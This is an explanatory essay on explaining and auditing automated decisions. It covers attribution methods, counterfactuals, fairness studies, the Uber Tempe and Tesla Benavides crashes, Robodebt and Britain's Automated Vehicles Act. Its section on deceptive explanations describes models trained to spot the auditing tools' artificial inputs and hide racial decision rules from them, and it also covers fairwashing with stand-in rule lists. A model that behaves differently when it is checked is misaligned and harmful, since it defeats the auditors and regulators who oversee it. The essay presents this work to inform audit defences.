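| Low | None | 70% |
| Ordinary | One | 60% |
| Low | One | 30% |

An applicant with a low income and one missed payment scores 30 percent, which is 50 points below an applicant with neither. If we add the low income first, it lowers the score by 10 points (80 to 70), and the missed payment then lowers it by 40 (70 to 30). If we add the missed payment first, it lowers the score by 20 points (80 to 60), and the low income then lowers it by 30 (60 to 30). Averaging the two orders gives 20 points to the low income and 30 to the missed payment, which add up to the full 50.

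Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets three conditions, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out. The shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting point. An absent fact must get no share. If the model changes so that a fact adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other facts, that fact's share must not fall.

The theorem does not specify what it means for a fact to be absent. Most models cannot run with the income left blank, so the software fills the gap with other people's incomes, and the result depends on whose incomes it uses. If it compares this applicant only with people who also have low incomes, income gets no points and the missed payment gets 40. Both explanations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups of people.

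### Stand-in models and "you would have been accepted if"

Another approach is to build a simple model that imitates the complex one. An analyst collects many of the complex model's decisions, fits a short list of rules to them, and measures how often the rules and the model agree, which is called fidelity. A simple model can also imitate the complex one only for cases similar to a particular case. A popular tool called LIME does this by making many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, running the complex model on them, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results, with the closest copies counting most in the fit.

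A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. A company can provide one without disclosing its model, which may be why the EU's highest court suggested something similar for credit scores.

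If the lender above requires a score of at least 50 percent, the applicant would have been accepted with no missed payment (70 percent) or with an ordinary income (60 percent). Both explanations are true, so the applicant could not challenge either as false, and the lender chooses which to send. A model with dozens of inputs allows many more such explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that a company can often justify a decision misleadingly by picking an explanation that leaves out sensitive traits.

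### Honest explanations that miss the problem

An explanation can also miss discrimination when nobody intends to hide it. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) describes a man rated as a good credit risk by a model. The explanation of his rating does not mention gender, yet all the real applicants who match it are men. Each fact in the explanation is accurate, and only a comparison with other applicants reveals the pattern.

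Chance can affect explanations too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers models whose inputs are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Because training involves random choices, one run may produce a model that relies mainly on income and another a model that relies mainly on the ratio, although both predict equally well. The paper proves that no ranking of such inputs can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. In its credit example, the explanation method SHAP ranks income first in about half of 20 retrainings. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

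This matters to American lenders, who must give specific reasons for a refusal, because the main reason could depend on a random number. An auditor checking whether a model relies on postcode, which is related to ethnic origin, could also get opposite answers from two models trained on the same data.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which cuts the rate of reversals in the ranking below 1 percent. Interchangeable inputs then tie, which describes the data more accurately than placing one above the other. But unless the lender also averages the models' predictions, the ranking describes the whole group of models rather than the one that refused the applicant.

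### Explanations designed to deceive

A dishonest company can choose a convenient explanation, or even build a model that discriminates completely while its explanations look harmless. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built such models in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*.

Both tools run the model on artificial cases, which often combine facts that no real person has. Slack and colleagues trained a second model to tell artificial cases from real ones. Their system then decided real cases by race alone and artificial cases by an irrelevant feature they had invented. Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed emissions tests in a similar way, by detecting the test and running differently during it.

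They tested the attack on the Florida records that ProPublica had used to examine the COMPAS risk score. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84 percent. SHAP was harder to fool, and the model built to fool it had to depart from the purely racial rule in 9 percent of cases. With two irrelevant features instead of one, the attack kept race out of first place in only 67 percent of SHAP's explanations.

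An auditor who compared outcomes would have caught these models immediately, because they gave the high-risk label to almost every Black defendant and almost nobody else. The attack works only on someone who examines the explanations instead of the decisions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and tested a new score for judging explanations, which always rated the correct explanation above the false ones. The score is a useful defence against this attack, though a company could look for a different attack.

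Stand-in models are open to a different abuse, which Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) call fairwashing. They trained a complex model on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of people it predicted to be high earners differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They then generated many short rule lists, favouring those that agreed with the model but had a smaller gap. The best one matched 90.8 percent of the model's predictions and had a gap of 5.8 points. A company could give that list to a regulator as an accurate summary of its system and so hide the larger gap.

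A stand-in with 90.8 percent fidelity can easily hide discrimination in the 9.2 percent of cases where it disagrees with the model. To cut the gap by 7.2 points, it needs to change its predictions for only 7.2 percent of women. If women are a third of the people in the data, that is 2.4 percent of everyone, so even a stand-in with 97 percent fidelity could hide as much. An auditor should therefore measure fidelity separately for each group. A large difference between groups is a warning sign, although *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* points out that any imperfect stand-in will show some difference.

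The deception worked less well for a model that predicted reoffending. The best stand-in halved the gap but agreed with the model only 74.8 percent of the time, which should make any regulator suspicious. Single decisions were easier to explain deceptively, because a stand-in for one decision has to match only that decision and there are many to choose from. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women rejected by the census model, all from parts of the data where it treated men and women differently. For each woman, the program found a rule list that gave the same answer as the model and showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

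### Do explanations help people notice discrimination?

Honest explanations might still help the staff who work with a biased system. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. They consulted a biased model that predicted on-time repayment for 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model had learned to mark down women's colleges. Some in each group also saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the model's prediction.

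The charts helped participants recognise the bias when gender was one of the facts, but not when the model relied on the college. In both versions, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women than people who did not, so their decisions were less fair, though more accurate by the study's measure. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped participants justify the model's unfair predictions to themselves.

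The researchers then told some participants that the model favoured men and showed them which colleges were mostly women's. This made participants who also had charts more aware of the unfairness and made their decisions fairer. Participants without charts also became more aware, but their decisions did not change significantly. The charts helped only when people also had information about groups, which a chart of one applicant leaves out.

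Adding detail to an explanation can make it more misleading. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted failure in the American bar exam for every Black man and success for everyone else. It was 93.7 percent accurate, less than the 94.8 percent achievable by predicting success for everybody. Some participants saw only the candidate's profile, the decision and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts and similar candidates. All the information was true, but none of it revealed the rule.

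People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others. With the simplest display, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other groups, and nobody worked out the rule.

The design of an explanation can also help people notice bias. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues studied 818 non-experts and several common ways of displaying explanations. Clearer displays helped people understand biased models, and people who understood the models better saw more bias in them and trusted them less. That is the right response to a biased model, but a company that judges its explanations by how much customers trust them would choose the less clear display.

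*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, but it is less certain than it looks. In the study, 48 people made parole decisions on their own, with simulated AI advice, and with that advice plus a simulated chart of the AI's ethnic bias. On average, a person's false alarm rates for Black and white candidates differed by 39.6 percentage points without advice, 19.8 with advice and 17.0 with advice and the chart.

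But participants judged 8 cases alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and a gap measured on fewer cases is larger on average, by chance alone. With these numbers of cases, someone who treated both races identically and wrongly refused 40 percent of the candidates who would not reoffend would show average gaps of about 36, 27 and 19 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but this calculation suggests that they could account for most of the improvement.

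People are better at spotting bias when they can see results for whole groups. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard of four fairness measures for software that suggests vacancies. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, although the median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 43 percent. They could find a gap without fully understanding the measures, which may be enough to raise an alarm but not to decide which measure a company should use.

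### The case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining complex models in high-stakes decisions and use models that are readable from the start. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out her core argument that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model in every case, it would be equivalent to that model and nobody would need the original.

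Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) summarises Rudin's claim that accuracy differs little when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income and past payments. Images are harder, and there Rudin objects to the usual explanation, a map of the areas that influenced the result. The map for "Siberian husky" can look almost the same as the map for "flute" on the same picture, so it doesn't show how the model used those areas.

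Readable models are sometimes less accurate than complex ones. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared them using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A complex model scored 0.917 and a readable one 0.900. A predictor built from the complex model's SHAP explanations scored 0.895, so the explanations carried nearly as much information as the readable model. The paper concludes that a complex model with explanations performs well, but acknowledges that this does not settle whether people can audit or contest its decisions. For those purposes, the small gap supports Rudin's case for readable models, because a lender could show applicants the actual rule while losing little accuracy.

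*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) notes that for some problems, no model that people can understand performs well enough. It cites the argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. That argument is strong for a system that detects more cancers on scans, but weaker for one that decides benefits claims, where claimants have a right to dispute the decision and the gain in accuracy may be slight.

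*No silver bullet* (2023) argues that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition, and that even models usually called readable, such as decision trees, need explaining. A tree with hundreds of branches does need explaining, so a law that simply required "interpretable" models would lead to disputes. A practical test would be whether an applicant's adviser, given the rule and the file, can work out the decision by hand.

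Reading a model's rules does not settle whether they are fair. Slack and colleagues cite legal scholars who found that bias is hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because seemingly neutral facts are correlated with protected characteristics. Amsterdam needed outcome tests to find the bias in its readable welfare model. A readable model does have the advantage that nobody can give a false account of it, provided an auditor checks that it is the model in use.

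### Explaining what a car did

A self-driving car cannot rely entirely on readable models, because it has to recognise people in camera images. The UK Government's 2022 advisory report on self-driving vehicles accepts that it may be impossible to know for certain why the software put an object in a particular category. The parts that set speed and direction, however, often follow rules that people wrote, which makes them easier to explain.

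The report therefore calls for explanations of key decisions, not of every calculation. The company behind a vehicle should design it so that someone can construct such an explanation in a defined test, and for the decisions leading up to a collision, near miss or other event the company must report. The explanation should be good enough to find the cause and correct it. It should go to crash investigators, the regulator and others whom the authorities have agreed in advance, who would not automatically include an injured pedestrian.

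The standard for explaining an automated vehicle's decisions is roughly the level of explanation needed to hold a human driver accountable. That is reasonable, since drivers cannot describe how their brains recognise a child but can say when they saw one and what they did next. An engineer can explain more than a driver can by replaying the vehicle's recorded data in a simulator with one detail changed. This gives a counterfactual explanation that others can check by repeating the run.

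In a survey of 4,860 British people that the report cites, 91 percent agreed that companies must be able to explain what their self-driving vehicles do. When asked to choose, 68 percent wanted companies to publish full details of how the AI works, and 12 percent would let companies keep those details private. But publishing everything about the image-recognition part would not explain it to the public.

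A good explanation of one crash also would not show whether the car protects everyone equally. Suppose an investigator finds that the software recognised a pedestrian late because the figure was small in the image. This explanation is accurate, does not mention age and would apply to a distant adult too. But Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap in detection between children and adults to size. The explanation does not reveal that gap, just as the loan chart shows a college but not that its students are women.

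### When an explanation is evidence

Explanations can show unfairness more easily than fairness. *ReasonX* (2026) applies the logic of paired tests to single decisions, changing one attribute and treating a reversed decision as initial evidence of discrimination that calls for further investigation. In its experiment, sex had the largest effect and age the next largest, while changing race alone never altered a prediction. The effect of sex is a reason to investigate the model, but the model could still discriminate by race through a related fact such as an address.

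To support a claim of fairness, an explanation has to cover how the system treats groups. Auditors can calculate attributions for thousands of people and compare the average for each group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses this approach. Suppose a lender refuses 30 percent of women and 20 percent of men, and the attributions trace most of the difference to gaps in employment. The lender can then check whether such gaps predict missed repayments well enough to justify their weight. The refusal rates establish the difference and the attributions suggest its source, but neither can settle whether the employment gaps are a good enough reason for it.

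For a refused applicant, the immediate use of an explanation is usually to correct an error. Someone who learns that a payment recorded as missed lowered their credit score by 30 points can produce the bank statement showing that it arrived on time. This works even if the lender's model is unfair to other people, but the explanation must accurately describe the model that made the decision, and someone at the lender must have the power to correct the record.

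## Who answers for a decision that no person made?

An explanation can show where a decision went wrong without settling who must answer for it. If a loan officer misreads a file, the bank answers for its employee, but if software misreads it, the companies that built, sold and use the software can each blame another. Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, taking the blame, paying for the damage or preventing a repeat, and different people may be responsible for each.

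### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can justly be blamed for what some machines do. The argument starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary product, control passes from the maker to the user through the operating instructions, whether written or implied. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

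Machines that keep learning in use break this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns the building's traffic by trial and error and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The building's staff gave no wrong command. The maker could not have predicted what the lift would learn in that building, and could not have prevented every mistake, because learning by trial and error requires some. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines, which few people would accept, or find new rules to close a gap in responsibility that the old rules cannot.

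The obvious reply is that people make many choices before such a machine acts. They pick the data, set the threshold and decide that the system is ready to sell. Matthias concedes part of this in footnotes. In one of the paper's examples, programmers made software that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no specialist. They set it to raise more false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer, and Matthias approves of the choice. But programmers could also make that choice badly, and they can answer for it. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a maker may be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warning of its dangers.

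Matthias gives his best defence in a further footnote. A maker may know that 97 percent of its lifts run close to their best performance, but this does not guarantee that a particular lift will work, so the figure doesn't help decide who is responsible when one fails. That argument has some force when one executive is stranded, but very little against a complaint of unfairness, which is about the failure rate itself. If a pedestrian detector misses children nearly twice as often as adults, its developer either measured the difference before release or chose not to measure it.

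The gap is also narrower for software that stops learning before it goes on sale, because the developer can test the exact version that customers will use. The remaining gap concerns rare events that careful people could not have foreseen. These happen with simpler machines too, and Matthias notes that society then blames nobody and shares the cost through taxes and insurance. Victims can therefore still receive compensation.

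### The person nearest the machine

People often do find somebody to blame, and it may be whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a highly automated system fails, a human operator may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame. EPIC, an association for ethnographers who work in industry, points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

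Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light led staff to think a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to a surprised crew. The operators made mistakes in both cases, but the system had put them in a position where they were likely to fail. A newspaper column on Elish's work, *This morning's Observer column*, places the operator of an Uber test car in the same position.

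Wagner made a similar point about reviewers who are liable for decisions they do not control. It is hard to tell a scapegoat from an operator who deserves some of the blame, and the metaphor provides no way to do so.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) comes closer to a test. Its title phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it expresses the demand that people, not computers, ultimately stay in control. The paper builds on the same philosophy of responsibility that Matthias used, in which people control an action if it comes from their own ability to respond to reasons. It sets two conditions for designers.

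- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. An emergency brake that stops for a child and ignores a plastic bag does this, because its makers' reason for fitting it was to protect people.
- **Tracing:** someone must be able to trace what the system does back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

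Neither condition requires a person to approve or even watch each action. A well-designed emergency brake can meet both with no person involved in the decision. A system may still fail both if it has reviewers who click "refuse" every 15 seconds.

### What the Uber car detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own experimental driving software. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and step in if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

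The software detected Herzberg 5.6 s before the impact, when the car was about 107 m away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Will stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Will stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Will stay still, or travel along the next lane |
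| 2.6 | Bicycle | Will stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, but software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The software discarded Herzberg's track each time it changed her label, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber's operators routinely met such pedestrians, and the company trained them for it.

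The pause at 1.2 s was deliberate. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very sudden change in braking, the software did nothing for one second while it checked that the danger was real or the operator took over. It did not tell the operator that it was waiting. Uber said the pause was meant to keep false alarms from causing violent, needless manoeuvres. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked firmly only if this would avoid the crash altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

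A rough calculation shows that the software's limits on braking did more harm than its pause. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg and travelling at 70 km/h. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard immediately, with 0.3 s for the brakes to build up force, it would have hit her at under 20 km/h instead of 63 km/h. If the software had skipped the pause but kept its limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking force could rise, the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h.

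The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and nobody had designed the brakes to choose between commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working. The warning came 2.5 s before impact and the braking 1.4 s before. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the car missed her, and in the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

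Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But independent track tests supported the result. In one, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

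### Who took the blame in Tempe

The operator was watching television. Streaming records show that the operator's account was playing a show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for most of the last 6 s before the crash. The operator steered 0.02 s before impact and braked 0.7 s after. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

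The Board also listed Uber's failures as contributing causes. About five months earlier, the company had removed the second employee from each car. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the video, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its rule on phones. It had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. It also had not done enough to guard against complacency, a clear risk for an operator who had completed the same route 73 times.

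Arizona had done little to check any of this. Its oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, and no state body collected safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

Only the operator faced prosecution. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The decision on whether to charge the operator was still open that November, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family within days of her death.

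The moral crumple zone fits this case only partly. The operator had real control and gave it up to watch a show, unlike a controller misled by a faulty light. But Uber had said it relied on the operator to make up for software that held back braking and a factory automatic braking system that was switched off, and it already had disciplinary records of operators looking at their phones.

The two conditions for meaningful control help to divide the blame. The software failed the tracking condition because it did not account for people crossing the road away from crossings, and because it gave more weight to avoiding false alarms than to preventing a crash. Whether the tracing condition was met is less clear. Uber's engineers understood the braking but relied on the operator to prevent a crash, and the operator was not carrying out that duty. Nobody both fully understood the situation and had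 the job of acting on it. The conditions do not set a penalty, and a company could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a junior employee as the person responsible.

Matthias's gap hardly applies to the Tempe crash. Uber's whole fleet of these cars ran the same fixed version of the software. People had chosen the one-second pause, the braking limits and the smaller crew, and Uber changed all of them after the crash. Prosecutors charged only the operator, though many other people's choices contributed to Herzberg's death.

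### The Benavides verdict

A civil court can divide responsibility in a way that a criminal court cannot. On 25 April 2019 in Florida, a driver using Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, bent down to pick up a dropped phone. The Model S went through a stop sign and a red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

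In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), puts Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. The driver had already settled with the families.

Tesla appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect, according to a legal news report of 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla has also pointed out that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The families reply that the driver was misled about how safe Autopilot was and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

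Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the $243 million verdict against Tesla could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*), and an association of manufacturers objects to punishing carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. Lawyers who represent injured people answer that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

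The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say Florida law requires. The effect of that limit depends on which compensation the court multiplies. Three times Tesla's own share of about $43 million is about $129 million, which would cut the $200 million in punitive damages by more than a third. But if Tesla's share was a third of the whole loss, the whole loss was about $130 million, and a limit of three times that would not reduce the punitive damages.

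The jury gave the driver two-thirds of the responsibility, which weakens the manufacturers' objection. Tesla's third reflects choices the company made years earlier about how to describe the system and where to let people use it. The punitive damages are harder to defend, since they bring Tesla's total bill to nearly twice the entire loss. That amount may be appropriate if the appeal court agrees that Tesla misled customers.

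### Robodebt

It was harder to determine who was responsible for Australia's Robodebt scheme than for either crash, although the scheme involved no learning software and no emergency. Between 2015 and 2019 the government's welfare agency used it to demand money from people it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the software took their yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

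Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other six months, correctly reporting no income. The software would spread the earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat the student as having hidden income while claiming. Officials had previously checked such mismatches, often with the employer, but under Robodebt the claimant had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The method was roughly accurate for people with steady wages but not for people with irregular wages, who are more likely to need benefits.

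In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel".

The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law. The proposal sent to ministers in 2015 omitted this advice. Tribunals later ruled against individual debts, but the agency did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and did not bind anyone else. Ministers could point to officials' assurances, officials could point to a policy that ministers had approved, and call-centre staff could point to the figure on the screen.

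Anyone could have understood the rule and seen from the start that it did not track the facts. Tracing failed even though some of the lawyers knew the problem, because the people who knew could not stop the scheme and those with the power to do so did not know or did not ask. Replacing officials with software had also removed the staff most likely to notice, case by case, that the debts were wrong.

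Consequences for individuals came late. In 2024 an official inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Australia's anti-corruption commission declined that year to investigate the people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed its decision in 2025. Taxpayers funded the refunds and compensation, including a further A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025.

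### Britain names the responsible party in advance

One remedy is to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does this for self-driving vehicles. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the vehicle drives. The entity must be financially sound and competent, and its name will appear on a public register.

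While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and, under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. The user must still respond when the car prompts them to take over, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Vehicles that need no user-in-charge will run under a licensed operator.

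If an authorised car runs a red light, nobody has committed the driving offence. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the government's explanatory notes, calls this a "traffic infraction", for which the entity responsible for the car can face civil sanctions, including fines and orders to put things right. The government can also withdraw the car's authorisation. Hiding safety information or giving false information is still a crime.

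This arrangement avoids Matthias's question, because the entity accepts responsibility whether or not anyone could have predicted what the software did. It also makes a moral crumple zone less likely, since the organisation that can change the software faces the sanctions. However, after a death the company may be fined without anyone being convicted, which some families will find hard to accept.

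The Act would not have protected the Tempe operator. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* explains that a car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A safety operator in a test car is there to do that. For the same reason, the driver of a car with Autopilot or an ordinary emergency brake remains responsible in the usual way, so the Act does not change the legal position of a British pedestrian whom the brake fails to detect.

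From 7 January 2027, the Act will also make it an offence to promote a car as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" unless the car is authorised, with penalties of up to two years in prison, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). "Autopilot" is not a restricted word, but the Act has a separate offence for marketing that is likely to confuse people about what a car can do.

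Most of the scheme is not yet working. The government consulted on a draft statement of safety principles from 17 June to 9 September 2026. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade association techUK, Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect, and another consultation on the wider rules should follow around the turn of the year. Authorised vehicles should be used more widely from 2027, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

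The UK's draft safety principles require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The cars must also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", according to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026). This second requirement goes further than the track tests for ordinary emergency brakes, since it would make a car's poor detection of children a reason to refuse authorisation. But the draft describes behaviour without setting numerical targets, so nobody can yet tell how large an increase in risk would be disproportionate.

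### Recording who was in control

Moving responsibility from the user to the entity works only if someone can establish which of them was driving, and two kinds of recorder help with this. All new cars in the European Union must have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. Cars that drive themselves under UN rules must also log each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre.

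The Tempe records show how useful this is. The operator told investigators that the phone was in a bag and that they had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log, the inward-facing camera and the streaming records contradicted this.

A recorder that logged only who was driving at the moment of collision would misleadingly have shown the operator in control, because the operator took the wheel 0.02 s before impact, which switched the software off. American regulators deal with this by requiring companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the previous 30 s. A log of who was in control would still omit the one-second pause, the changing labels and the disabled Volvo brake. Volvo's safety module recorded nothing about the approach because its systems were off, and the investigators learned the rest from Uber's data.

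Relying on the company for data is a weakness. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it did not have important data from the crash. The families hired a specialist who recovered it from a chip in the car, and Tesla later acknowledged that a copy had been on its own servers. The families could afford the specialist because a large claim was at stake. Britain's Act gives the government powers to demand information and investigate incidents, but an injured person will need access to the data too.

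Organisations that make decisions at a desk can keep an equivalent record, such as the staff records that could settle Uber's dispute over its drivers' accounts. In the Robodebt case, a log of each debt would have shown only that the software had applied the averaging rule correctly. Establishing who was responsible required the 2014 legal advice and a record of who had received it and who had decided to go ahead.

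## How can an organisation show that its system is fair?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as fairness, in a stated setting. Its authors have to write down the claim, the argument for it, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds. This makes it easier to spot an omission like the one in the Robodebt proposal, which reached Australian ministers in 2015 without the lawyers' advice that the scheme needed a change in the law.

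A carmaker might claim that its emergency brake protects children as well as adults. The argument could be that the brake protects a pedestrian if the software detects them in time and the car brakes hard enough. Braking force does not depend on who the pedestrian is, so any difference in protection must come from detection. The evidence would be track and simulator runs that record when the software detects a child dummy and an adult dummy. The conditions might be a dry road, speeds of up to 50 km/h and one version of the software.

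Writing the argument out shows that its weak step is the assumption that braking force doesn't depend on the pedestrian. That assumption is false if the software brakes more gently when it is less sure what it has detected. In one of AAA's night-time tests, a Malibu hit the dummy because it braked too gently. A critic who knows this can ask for evidence on braking force without seeing the code.

Engineers have long made cases of this kind for safety. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after a fire at Windscale in 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing adopted them after their own disasters. The regulator sets a goal, and the company chooses how to meet it and must show that it has. This approach suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

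### A template for ethical claims

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. Its template, PRAISE, begins with the claim that using a system for its intended purpose is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to use it. To support the claim, an organisation must argue that the system benefits people, causes no unjustified harm, respects their autonomy and distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. The organisation must also be open about the system and its own decisions.

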